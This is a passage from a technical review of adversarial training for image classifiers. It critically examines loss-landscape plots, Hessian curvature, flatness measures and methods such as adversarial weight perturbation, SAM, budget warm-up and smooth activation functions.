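The n terms (v · uᵢ)² add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/n. The average curvature along a random direction is therefore (λ₁ + … + λₙ)/n, the trace of H divided by the number of parameters. One eigenvalue of 2,000 among 11 million adds only about 0.0002 to this average. If all the other eigenvalues were zero, a typical random move would have to be about √n, or 3,300, times as long as a move along the top eigenvector to raise the loss by the same amount.

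Filter normalisation changes the weighting but still gives an average. The average curvature along a filter-normalised direction is

Σ_j ‖θ_j‖² · trace(H_j) / n_j,

where H_j is the block of the Hessian for filter j and n_j is the number of weights in that filter. Rescaling a filter in a way that leaves the predictions unchanged also leaves this sum unchanged. But a single very steep direction can still disappear among the rest.

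Measurements on a real network show a similar gap. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, random changes to the weights of an adversarially trained network had an obvious effect on the loss only when they were as large as the weights. A change chosen to increase the loss raised it sharply at only 0.5% of the size of the weights.

The same paper takes the similarity of slices along ten random directions as a sign that the method is reliable. The similarity shows that the average curvature is stable, but not that it is representative. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the curvature along random directions has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/k), which is 4.5% for k = 1,000. Ten random slices should therefore look similar if many directions contribute to the average, however steep the steepest one is.

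A random slice can even make a saddle look like a minimum. If 1,000 eigenvalues are 1, one is −10 and the rest are zero, almost every random slice curves upwards, although the loss falls along one direction. Li and colleagues point out that downward curvature in a random slice proves that the full loss curves downwards in some direction, but upward curvature doesn't rule this out. They therefore computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues across their surfaces. Where the surface looked convex, the negative eigenvalues were small, and for the DenseNet architecture they stayed below 1% of the positive ones over a large region.

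Random slices can still show large differences. Li and colleagues compared networks with and without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. At 20 layers, both kinds had similar loss surfaces. At 56 layers, the network without skip connections had a jagged surface and needed a starting learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. At 156 layers, SGD could not train the network without them. These plots are persuasive because separate evidence from training supports them. They concern clean data, and plots comparing attack budgets would need a similar check against training results.

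Plots along random directions are also a poor guide to what the optimiser encountered. Two random vectors with 11 million entries have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.0002, so a random plane captures almost none of the path that training took. Li and colleagues instead used principal component analysis to find the directions along which copies of the network saved during training differed most. Two of these directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation along the path.

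### Slices along steep directions

Liu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both plotted the adversarial loss over the plane spanned by the top two Hessian eigenvectors. Near the trained model, at the centre of the plot, such a surface mostly repeats the information in the eigenvalues. If the slope at the centre is close to zero, moving a distance a along the first eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λ₁a², where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue. The plot is therefore not independent evidence of high curvature, but it can show how far from the centre this approximation remains accurate. If the eigenvalue is computed with fixed attacks and the plot with attacks recomputed at each point, a rise faster than ½λ₁a² very close to the centre would suggest that the changing attack adds curvature.

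The plots in each set are hard to compare by eye because their vertical scales vary. Liu and colleagues use a different scale for MNIST at a budget of 0.4 than for the smaller budgets, and Zhong and colleagues use a different scale for each of the four norms, as both groups state in their captions. A bowl that rises by 0.1 looks the same as one that rises by 10 if each fills its own axis, so readers have to compare the numbers on the axes.

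The horizontal axes are a problem too, because they measure plain distance in parameter space, which depends on the scale of the weights.

Zhong and colleagues infer from their loss surfaces that small parameter changes make the ℓ0 loss rise abruptly. That inference is about how fast the loss changes, and a loss can be very steep even if its gradient has no jumps.

Stutz and colleagues tested how well flatness in loss plots matches robustness. They plotted the loss along ten random directions and ten adversarial ones, chosen to raise the loss. They reran the attack at every point and scaled each layer's part of the direction to the length of that layer's weights. Because of this scaling, halving or doubling the network's weights left the plot unchanged.

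How flat the loss looked in plots was not consistently related to robustness, and it depended on the direction plotted. Training with smaller batches or with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, produced more robust networks, but their loss looked *less* flat. A network trained with adversarial changes to its weights looked flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones.

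Even that last impression conflicts with a direct measurement. Stutz and colleagues searched for the largest rise in adversarial loss when each layer could move by at most 0.075% of its length. They found a rise of 2.68 for this network and 6.48 for their ordinary adversarially trained one, so this network was flatter by this measure even though it looked sharp in the plot. The plot and the measurement can both be correct if the loss rises slowly at first and steeply further out. But a reader who saw only the plot would probably misjudge the loss close to the trained weights.

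### Kinks, coarse grids and random starts

Plots are even weaker evidence of kinks. Suppose a slice is plotted at points 0.05 apart, and the loss is |a − 0.025|, with a kink halfway between two of them. A parabola of curvature 100 between 0.015 and 0.035 can replace the kink and join the straight lines smoothly. The new loss has a Lipschitz gradient but the same value at every plotted point. Plotting software can also mislead, because joining the points with straight lines creates corners and smooth interpolation removes them.

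As with finite differences, refining the grid helps distinguish a smooth curve from a kink. The change in slope between neighbouring segments eventually shrinks in proportion to the spacing on a smooth curve, but not across a kink. No finite grid can prove that a kink exists, but it can put an upper limit on the width of a bend.

Plotting the loss on a single image also helps, because averaging over a large training set makes each image's kink too small to see. A visible kink in the average would mean that the attacks on many images switch at almost the same point, or that the kink is an artifact of the plot.

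PGD's random starts can make the loss look rougher than it is. If they change the average loss of a fixed network by about 0.001 from run to run, a curvature estimate from three neighbouring points 0.05 apart has a random error of about 1. With points 0.01 apart, the error is about 25, so refining the grid makes the noise worse. Using the same starting perturbation for each image at every plotted point removes this source of noise. Repeating the whole slice with other starts then shows which features remain.

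The choice of what to plot can also add a fold. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* includes two-dimensional plots of the absolute difference between the loss at each point and the loss at the centre. In these plots, a drop below the central value appears as a rise, so a smooth slope through the centre becomes a V-shaped valley with a fold that the loss doesn't have. Plotting the signed difference avoids this.

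### Paths between trained networks

Slices can also connect two networks. The simplest path is the straight line that Li and colleagues used for their batch-size comparison, but a high loss along it may mean little, because it can occur even when both networks compute the same function. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, has two hidden units with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units doesn't change the function. Halfway between the original and swapped networks, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

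Curved paths can go around such obstacles. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and connected each pair with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few control points. For MNIST they used one control point, θ̂, between the trained networks θ₀ and θ₂:

B(t) = (1 − t)² θ₀ + 2t(1 − t) θ̂ + t² θ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

They trained θ̂ to minimise the average loss at random points along the curve, using three control points for CIFAR-10. Before evaluating each network on the path, they recalculated its batch normalisation statistics so that stale averages would not raise the loss.

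Liu and colleagues easily found curves between minima along which the loss stayed low when there was no attack or the attack budget was small. With larger budgets, the loss rose between the ends of the curve. They concluded that the minima are then less well connected, which makes it harder for the optimiser to find one.

The first conclusion is plausible but not certain. The barrier along one path is only an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier, and a curve with more control points might have a lower one. Finding the path also means minimising an adversarial loss, which Liu and colleagues say gets harder as the budget grows, so the search may have stopped before reaching the best curve.

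The second conclusion doesn't follow. Training starts from random weights and needs to reach only one minimum, so it doesn't have to cross from one to another. A barrier obstructs training only if it lies between the starting point and every good solution. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 with a barrier of height 1 between them, but gradient descent with small steps reaches one of them from any nearby starting point except exactly zero.

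### What a plot should state

A plot is useful as evidence if another researcher could reproduce it. Researchers should state in the caption or text whether the loss is clean or adversarial, which images it covers, and how they handled batch normalisation at the perturbed weights. For an adversarial loss, they should also give the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps, how they handled random starts, and whether they reran the attack at every point. They should explain how they chose and scaled the directions, and give the grid spacing. Plots meant for comparison should use the same axes, and the loss at the centre should be stated separately.

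Which slice of the loss to plot depends on the claim. No slice measures how long training takes, so a claim that larger perturbation budgets slow training also needs evidence from training runs.

| Claim | Suitable slice | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets sharpen typical directions | Several random directions with filter normalisation | The rise in loss is no larger at larger budgets |
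| Larger budgets sharpen the steepest directions | Top eigenvectors or adversarial weight directions, with distances relative to the weights | The rise at the same relative distance is no larger at larger budgets |
| The changing attack adds curvature along a direction | The same direction twice, with fixed and with new attacks | The two curves coincide |
| The loss on an image has a kink | One image with a fixed random start, on finer and finer grids | The change in slope shrinks in proportion to the spacing |

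## Does curvature say something about generalisation instead?

A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. It misclassified 10.7% of attacked training images but 62.8% of attacked test images. Training had worked, yet the loss around the final weights was steep. High curvature could therefore indicate poor generalisation without indicating difficult training, and evidence for one claim doesn't support the other.

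### Why a sharp minimum might generalise badly

The usual argument is that the test loss has its minimum in a slightly different place from the training loss. Suppose the training loss is ½λθ² and the test loss is ½λ(θ − s)². Training ends at θ = 0, where the test loss is ½λs², so for a fixed shift s the test loss is proportional to the curvature λ.

But the shift may depend on the curvature. If the test loss is instead ½λθ² − gθ, its minimum is at g/λ, and the test loss at θ = 0 exceeds that minimum by g²/(2λ), so the sharper loss generalises better. Even in this simple model, then, we need experiments to determine whether flatness helps.

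### Robust overfitting

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tracked sharpness and robustness while training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. By the end of training, the network withstood the attack on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. This is robust overfitting, in which test robustness falls while training robustness keeps rising.

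Slices of the adversarial loss along random directions stayed flat until the peak, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under ℓ2 attacks and with two other learning-rate schedules.

The timing suggests that the tenfold drop in learning rate at epoch 100 could be a common cause, since a lower rate lets training settle in more curved regions and fit individual images more closely. A run at a constant learning rate would help separate these effects. Such a run is feasible because Stutz and colleagues found that robust overfitting also occurs at a constant rate.

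Among five training methods, stopping early gave the flattest slice of the loss landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but other methods were more robust on test images. The early-stopped network withstood the attack on only about 60% of its *training* images, which left little room for a gap. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label can be perfectly flat and have almost no gap, but it is useless.

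### Adversarial weight perturbation

The same paper introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to keep its adversarial loss low even when its weights change in a harmful direction. It aims to solve

min over θ of max { L_adv(θ + v) : ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l },

where v is the change to the weights and γ limits its size relative to each layer. One update goes as follows:

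1. Attack each image in the batch with ten PGD steps, using the current weights θ.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
3. Move the weights a short way *along* that gradient, which raises the loss, to reach θ + v.
4. Compute the gradient again at θ + v, on the same attacked images.
5. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step against this second gradient.

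An ordinary update needs about eleven gradient calculations, ten for the attack and one for the weights. AWP adds one more, and measured training time rose by about 8%.

The table gives the share of test images on which a PreActResNet-18 withstood a 20-step PGD attack under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Best epoch, ordinary | Best epoch, AWP | Last epoch, ordinary | Last epoch, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
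| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 30.7% | 20.8% | 30.3% |
| SVHN | 53.4% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |

The larger gains are at the last epoch, so AWP mainly prevents robust overfitting. AWP also improved accuracy under the stronger ensemble of attacks by Croce and Hein, from 52.6% to 54.0% on a larger network. Adding AWP to TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, raised accuracy under the same attacks from 53.1% to 56.2%.

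These gains are good evidence that AWP works, but weaker evidence that it works because the loss is flatter. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the AWP network misclassified 43.1% of attacked training images, about four times as many as the ordinary network. AutoAugment, which distorts the training images heavily without perturbing the weights, had a similar effect. Its robust error was 47.9% on training images and 54.0% on test images, compared with AWP's 54.3% on the latter. Both methods may help mainly by stopping the network from fitting its training images too closely. Too much flattening also hurts. At γ = 0.02, AWP gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap of all the settings, but robustness fell on both training and test images.

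The theoretical argument for AWP uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives an upper limit on the expected test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The bound is the sum of the training error, the average rise in training error caused by the noise, and a term for the network's complexity. AWP limits the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each weight, the complexity term is at least 4√(‖θ‖²/(2σ²N)), where N is the number of training images. With 11 million weights, 50,000 images and noise half as long as the weight vector, it exceeds 80. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information here. The bound also applies most directly to random changes in the weights, but training with such changes, whatever their size, hardly improved test robustness.

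### Sharpness-aware minimisation

AWP closely resembles sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues developed for ordinary training. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes SAM as taking a gradient step that raises the loss, then computing its descent step from the perturbed weights. Standard SAM gives the whole perturbation one fixed length r, while AWP scales the perturbation to each layer and uses attacked images.

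This can lead to flatter minima, as in the two-parameter loss ½x²y², whose minima at x = 0 have curvature y². Near such a minimum, the gradient lies almost entirely along x, so SAM's first step moves x by about r. The slope along y is then about r²y, so the descent step moves y towards zero. Repeating these steps lowers the curvature, even though the loss was already close to zero.

SAM doesn't always find flatter minima. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that SAM, weight decay and data augmentation often led to *sharper* minima, which could coincide with better generalisation and robustness. In synthetic classification tasks, a tighter decision boundary could also increase sharpness when the network generalised perfectly. They conclude that sharpness depends partly on the function the network has to learn. Stutz and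 colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay and AutoAugment made the adversarial loss flatter. A technique's effect on sharpness therefore seems to vary with the task and the measure.

### Flatness as a number

Stutz and colleagues replaced visual comparisons with two measurements. Let ν be a change to the weights that moves each layer by at most a fraction ξ of its length. Their average-case flatness is

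average over random ν of L_adv(θ + ν), minus L_adv(θ),

and their worst-case flatness is

max over ν of L_adv(θ + ν), minus L_adv(θ).

Despite the names, a larger value means a less flat loss. They computed both measures on 1,000 test images. For the average, they drew ten random weight changes with ξ = 0.5 and attacked the images again after each. For the worst case, they searched for the weight change and the image perturbations together, with ξ well below 1%. Because the weight changes are scaled to each layer, as in their plots, both measures are almost independent of the scale of the weights.

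Across their networks, the Pearson correlation with the adversarial loss on test images was 0.85 for the average-case measure and 0.54 for the worst-case measure. Part of that difference may be noise, since retraining the same baseline changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1. The average-case measure on the *clean* loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with the adversarial test loss, so the choice of loss for the measure matters.

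A correlation of 0.85 is high, but some of it may come from the scale of the network's scores. When a network is confidently wrong, its loss is roughly the gap between the scores of its chosen class and the correct class. Doubling the final layer's weights and biases changes no predictions, but it doubles this gap and roughly doubles the rise in loss under the same relative change to the weights.

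Label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence during training, fits this explanation. It roughly halved the average-case measure, from 1.21 to 0.65, but reduced robust test error only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Stutz and colleagues note that when the adversarial loss is above about 2.3, the loss of a random guess among ten classes, lowering it has little effect on robust error.

Robust error is therefore a stricter test. Over the 19 networks in their main table, the correlation between average-case flatness (where higher values mean a sharper loss landscape) and robust test error is about 0.66. With robust error on the *training* images it is about −0.86, so the networks that fitted their training images best tended to have the sharpest landscapes. This is the opposite of what one would expect if sharpness were a sign of difficulty in training. The link with test robustness may also arise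 largely because networks that fit less closely are both flatter and less prone to overfitting.

### Why the top eigenvalue tells a different story

Stutz and colleagues also computed top Hessian eigenvalues and found no clear relation to robustness across networks.

| Training method | Robust error, training | Robust error, test | Average-case flatness (lower is flatter) | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
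| Ordinary adversarial training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 1.21 | 1990 |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2484 |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks flat minima | 46.1% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 5773 |
| Added task of predicting image rotation | 45.0% | 57.1% | 0.33 | 389 |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 0.57 | 947 |
| AWP | 43.1% | 54.3% | 0.35 | 1200 |

Entropy-SGD produced the network that was flattest by the average-case measure but had the largest Hessian eigenvalue. This is possible because, as with random slices, one steep direction hardly affects the average. Stutz and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to the effect of weight scale on the eigenvalues.

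They computed these eigenvalues on the clean loss, so the result doesn't test whether the curvature of the adversarial loss predicts robustness. The sample is also small. Across the nine networks for which they list eigenvalues, excluding the rescaled copies, the correlation with robust test error is about 0.24, and leaving out Entropy-SGD raises it to 0.45.

Within a single training run, the top eigenvalue rose along with robust overfitting. This is compatible with the weak relation across networks, because the training method stays the same throughout a run. However, the learning rate fell tenfold shortly before overfitting began, so here too the drop may have caused both the rise and the overfitting.

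### When a flatness bound fails

Even a correct bound on curvature can give a false guarantee of robustness. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a certificate by Walter and colleagues that uses the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights to bound how much a small change to the input can raise the loss.

Opazo's counterexample has three training inputs, all equal to 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. The three gradients cancel at that point, but none is zero. Changing the input of an example with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 therefore raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times the certified limit. The certificate is wrong because its derivation equates a zero average gradient with a zero gradient on every example.

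The curvature bound has a second flaw. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class leaves the predictions unchanged but can make the bound arbitrarily large. Opazo's experiments do not involve adversarial training, but both flaws could affect any attempt to infer a network's robustness from the flatness of the loss around its weights.

### Replacing one training image

Kinks enter the theory of generalisation through algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training example is replaced. A training image differs from a new image only in that the model trained on it, so if replacing that image would hardly have changed the model, the model's loss on it can't be much lower than on a new image. If replacing one example moves the final parameters by at most Δ on average, and the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters with constant L_θ, the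 expected gap between training and test loss is at most L_θΔ.

Theorists bound Δ by comparing two runs of SGD that start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order, on datasets that differ in one example. On most steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex with a Lipschitz gradient and the steps are short enough, such a step never moves the two models further apart. They can move further apart only when the runs draw the replaced example, which happens with probability 1/N at each step.

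A kink removes this protection. Suppose the two models are at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01, and both take a gradient step with step size 0.1 on the same example, whose loss is |θ|. They move to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) applies an existing bound for convex losses with kinks. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the inequality of Liu and colleagues, in which the gradient can jump by at most 2εL_θx. For T steps of size η, the papers bound the distance between the two models as follows, up to constant factors.

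| Assumption | Part due to kinks | Part due to the replaced example |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz gradient | none | L_θηT/N |
| Any kinks (Xing and colleagues) | L_θη√T | L_θηT/N |
| Jumps of at most 2εL_θx (Xiao and colleagues) | εL_θxηT | L_θηT/N |

The kink term in Xing and colleagues' bound is nearly 180 times the other term for 50,000 images and 78,000 updates, about the length of a 200-epoch run. They also prove that a kink term of order η√T is unavoidable for some losses, even when the clean loss is smooth. In theory, taking N² steps of size N^(−3/2) would control the bound, but that means 2.5 billion steps for CIFAR-10, and they call this choice impractical.

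Their bound depends on the steepness of the loss, the step size, the length of training and the number of images, but not on ε. As Xiao and colleagues point out, it therefore gives the same value for a negligible attack as for a strong one. Xiao and colleagues' own bound grows with ε and reduces to the ordinary result when ε is zero. The constant L_θx, which limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the image, determines how much each unit of ε adds to the bound.

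Adding the usual limit on optimisation error gives a bound that falls and then rises as training continues. Xiao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for robust overfitting and the benefit of early stopping. When they trained at a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy did fall faster for larger budgets.

One weakness of the explanation is that the proof allows the full jump of 2εL_θx at every step, though this is only an upper limit. Another is that the kink term doesn't shrink as N grows, although Stutz and colleagues got their most robust network, with a test error of 48.9%, by adding more training images.

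The bound also fits the timing of robust overfitting poorly. It grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. Xiao and colleagues' main experiments used the same learning-rate schedule as Xu and Zhang, with tenfold cuts at epochs 100 and 150. About 95% of the bound's growth therefore comes in the first 100 epochs, but robust overfitting starts only around epoch 100. The theorem can still hold, since an upper bound can be loose, but something else must determine when overfitting begins.

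*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) focuses on how much the attack's perturbations change when the weights change. If the two changes stay proportional, the paper's generalisation bound shrinks as 1/N for a fixed number of training steps, where N is the number of training images. But for non-convex losses, the bound at least doubles with each step, even without an attack. After 15 steps, this growth already outweighs the reduction from having 50,000 images.

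Their experiments are more informative than the bound. They blame robust overfitting on the jumps that the sign function causes in PGD. To test this, they replaced sign(z) with the smooth function tanh(γz), where γ now controls its steepness at zero. With γ = 100,000, nearly the sign function, the usual robust overfitting appeared. With γ = 10, test error under the attack used in training did not climb late in the run. But that network remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on its training images, so the smoother attack was also weaker, which may be why the network overfitted less.

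## Does training improve when the loss is made smoother?

Most attempts to smooth adversarial training, including Tian and Mao's smoother version of PGD, change several things at once. A better result counts as evidence for the benefit of smoothness only if the loss became smoother as a function of the parameters and the other changes can't explain the improvement. A lower adversarial loss on training images suggests easier optimisation, whereas an improvement only on test images may come from less overfitting, as it may with adversarial weight perturbation.

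### Raising the attack budget gradually

Liu and colleagues proposed budget warm-up as a remedy for the difficulties they attribute to large budgets. The budget starts at zero and rises with the epoch d over a period of D epochs, until it reaches its target. Their linear and cosine schedules are

ε(d) = min( ε_target, ε_max · d/D ) and

ε(d) = min( ε_target, ½ ε_max (1 − cos(πd/D)) ).

The CIFAR-10 experiments use an ε_target of 8/255 and an ε_max of 16/255, so both schedules reach the full budget halfway through the period D. If D covers the whole 200-epoch run, ResNet18 is first trained on full-strength attacks at epoch 100, when its learning rate also falls tenfold.

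They also tested a periodic version, which resets the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. It saves a model at the end of each of the three periods and combines the three models' predictions. The table gives robust error on test images under the PGD attack used in training.

| Network and training | Constant budget | Linear warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, single model | 55.00% | 53.46% |
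| ResNet18, resets and three models | 48.98% | 48.60% |
| VGG, single model | 56.22% | 56.09% |
| VGG, resets and three models | 54.24% | 53.03% |
| LeNet on MNIST, budget 0.4, single model | 8.58% | 6.69% |

For ResNet18, the full method lowers robust error by 6.4 points, but resets and ensembling with a constant budget lower it by 6.0. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues asked how the method performs without the ensemble, and the published results don't separate the ensemble's effect from that of the resets. The resets may help by interrupting robust overfitting, since the last model trains for only 50 epochs after its reset. With a constant budget, they also raised the error on clean images from 18.6% to 21.0%, as one might expect from a shorter final stage of training.

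Warm-up alone lowered ResNet18's robust error by 1.5 points, several times the variation between runs. For the single VGG model, the difference was 0.13 points, well within that variation, although the error on clean images fell from 28.3% to 23.6%. Another reviewer called the gains small and thought the paper's claims were slightly overstated.

The MNIST experiments are stronger evidence that budget warm-up helps optimisation. Liu and colleagues trained LeNet at a budget of 0.4 with many constant learning rates. Budget warm-up gave good results over a wider range of these rates, speeding up training at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. They also tried keeping the budget constant and warming up the learning rate over the first ten epochs. This did worse than budget warm-up at a final rate of 0.0001, and some runs failed to converge at 0.0003 and 0.001. Warming up the learning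 rate is therefore not enough, although ten epochs may be too short for a fair comparison.

The clearest result comes from narrow networks. Liu and colleagues cut LeNet's two convolutional layers from 32 and 64 channels to 8 and 16, and then to 4 and 8. Both narrow versions failed to train with a constant perturbation budget but reached competitive robustness with warm-up, so the failure was in the optimisation.

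Warm-up does not make the final loss smoother. Once the budget reaches its target, the network is trained on the same adversarial loss as it would be without warm-up, but from a different starting point. Liu and colleagues computed Hessian eigenvalues for networks trained with constant budgets but not for those trained with warm-up, so their results don't show whether training with warm-up follows a smoother path.

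A model with two weights shows how warm-up can help without avoiding any kinks. Its score is w₁w₂x, the input is x = 1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂x)). With a budget of 0.9, the attacker always picks x = 0.1 while both weights are positive, so the attack never switches. But near zero, the weights grow at a rate proportional to the attacked input. Measure time as the number of steps multiplied by a small step size. Growing both weights from 0.01 to 0.1 then takes about 4.6 units without an attack, 46 with the full attack, and 5.2 if the budget rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 over 20 units. Warm-up helps here because the model leaves a flat region before the attack removes most of the input. This is also the most likely explanation for the narrow networks.

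### Smooth activation functions

Replacing ReLUs with smooth units, whose first derivative is continuous, removes the kinks that come from the network itself but leaves those that arise when the attack switches from one perturbation to another. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested this replacement in *Smooth Adversarial Training* by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. Their ReLU baseline classified 33.0% of test images correctly under a 200-step PGD attack.

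They first kept the ReLU for computing predictions but, for computing gradients, replaced its derivative, which jumps from 0 to 1, with 1/(1 + exp(−10z)), which rises continuously. Robust accuracy increased to 34.5% when only the attack used the new derivative, 35.8% when only the parameter update used it, and 36.9% when both did. Using it only in the parameter update also lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59.

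This is evidence of better optimisation, but not of a smoother landscape. The network still computed its predictions with ReLUs, so the loss for any given parameters and inputs was unchanged. The optimiser followed a direction that was no longer the true gradient. The substitution also lowered the loss in clean training, from 1.22 to 1.18, so its benefit is not specific to adversarial training.

Using smooth units for the predictions as well gave larger gains. Parametric Softplus, log(1 + exp(10z))/10, reached 38.7%, and SiLU, z/(1 + exp(−z)), reached 42.3%. Both respond to negative inputs, which could itself account for the gains, so Xie and colleagues designed a smooth unit that outputs zero for all negative inputs, like the ReLU. It reached 40.3%, so most of the gain can't come from responding to negative inputs.

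Their most careful control compared two activation functions, ELU and CELU. Both output z for positive inputs. For negative inputs, ELU outputs α(exp(z) − 1) and CELU outputs α(exp(z/α) − 1). At α = 1 they are identical and smooth, and robust accuracy was 41.1%. At α = 2, ELU has a kink at zero and its accuracy fell by 7.9 points, while CELU remains smooth and its accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. However, the slope of ELU at α = 2 approaches 2 just below zero, whereas the slope of CELU never exceeds 1, so ELU also amplifies small negative inputs. Testing ELU at α = 0.5, which has a kink but no slope above 1, would help separate the effect of the kink from the effect of the amplification.

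The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 and one-step training at 8/255, the smooth units Softplus and GELU raised robust accuracy by 2.3 and 0.7 points. SiLU and ELU, which are also smooth, significantly reduced it and increased the *training* error by 4.1% and 10.6%. If smoother units always made optimisation easier, training error should have fallen.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern with a ten-step attack. They measured an activation function's curvature by its largest second derivative. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. LiSHT is the smooth function z · tanh(z).

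| Unit | Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images, last epoch | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | none (kink) | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

SiLU fits the training images far worse than ReLU but is about equally robust on test images. LiSHT is also smooth, but it fits the training images better than ReLU does. Its shape differs too, since it approximates |z|. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was more robust than ReLU at the last epoch (24.3% against 18.8%), but their best checkpoints were almost equal (25.8% and 25.9%). SiLU, which has low curvature, prevented the late decline in robustness without raising the peak, so it worked as a regulariser.

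An activation function that isn't smooth can also prevent robust overfitting. LeakyReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and a smaller positive slope for negative ones, with a kink at zero. Singla and colleagues found that it prevented robust overfitting when the two slopes were close enough. The network is then nearly linear, which limits how closely it can fit individual images. Stutz and colleagues tested the smooth activation functions SiLU, GELU and MiSH, and found that they gave little extra robustness once the networks had overfitted.

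The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results may disagree because the networks fit their data to different degrees. The ImageNet network had a high training loss, so better gradients could help it, whereas networks on CIFAR-10 have more to gain from fitting less closely. The difference in attacks could also matter, because a smooth network gives a one-step attack more useful gradients.

Xie and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of the image, and Singla and colleagues computed the top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the image. Neither group measured curvature over the parameters. The two kinds of curvature are related, because in a two-layer network with score w₂ · σ(W₁x), the unit's second derivative σ″ appears in the second derivatives of the score with respect to both x and W₁. Low-curvature units may well reduce curvature over the parameters too, but testing this requires measuring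 that curvature.

### Soft labels and mixed losses

Zhong and colleagues tried to smooth the loss in one-step training against sparse attacks, where catastrophic overfitting is severe. They used two techniques and gave a theorem for each.

A hard label puts all its weight on the correct class, while a soft label spreads some of it over the others. By Theorem 4.1, soft labels make the adversarial loss less steep, or at least no steeper. If no class's score changes faster than L_θ as the parameters move, the loss changes no faster than 2L_θ times the label weight on the classes whose probability rises between two parameter settings. This weight is 1 for a hard label but less than 1 for a soft label, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together.

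The reduction in the bound can be tiny. If the label gives the correct class 0.91 and the nine others 0.01 each, all but one of the classes can become more probable at once, and the bound then falls only from 2L_θ to 1.98L_θ. The theorem also concerns steepness, not kinks, and Zhong and colleagues note that soft labels do not change their bound on changes in the gradient.

Theorem 4.2 does concern such changes. It replaces the adversarial loss with the mixture

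(1 − α) L(θ) + α L_adv(θ),

where α lies between 0 and 1. This α is unrelated to the one in ELU. In the bound on the change in gradient, the term for the moving attack shrinks from L_θx‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ to αL_θx‖δ₁ − δ₂‖, and the constant term shrinks from 4L_θ to 2(1 + α)L_θ. The constant is an artefact of the proof, as before, but the first change is real. Only the adversarial part has kinks caused by the attack, so mixing multiplies every such jump by α. Zhong and colleagues used α = 0.75, which makes the jumps 25% smaller and leaves them in the same places.

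Mixing the clean and adversarial losses also changes which parameters minimize the loss. In the one-parameter model with a budget of 1.2, the adversarial loss has its minimum at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. Its slopes on either side are −0.1 and 1.1, and the clean loss has slope 0.5 there. At α = 0.75 the mixture has slopes of 0.05 and 0.95, so gradient descent passes through zero and stops at about θ = −0.74. The kink at zero remains, and the model now classifies the clean input correctly mainly because the task is easier.

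Zhong and colleagues tested many combinations on CIFAR-10. The most effective soft labels came from self-adaptive training. From the middle of training on, this method replaces each image's label with 90% of the previous label plus 10% of the network's current prediction. It also gives less weight to images with uncertain labels. The table shows robust accuracy under a strong ensemble of attacks that may change 20 pixels.

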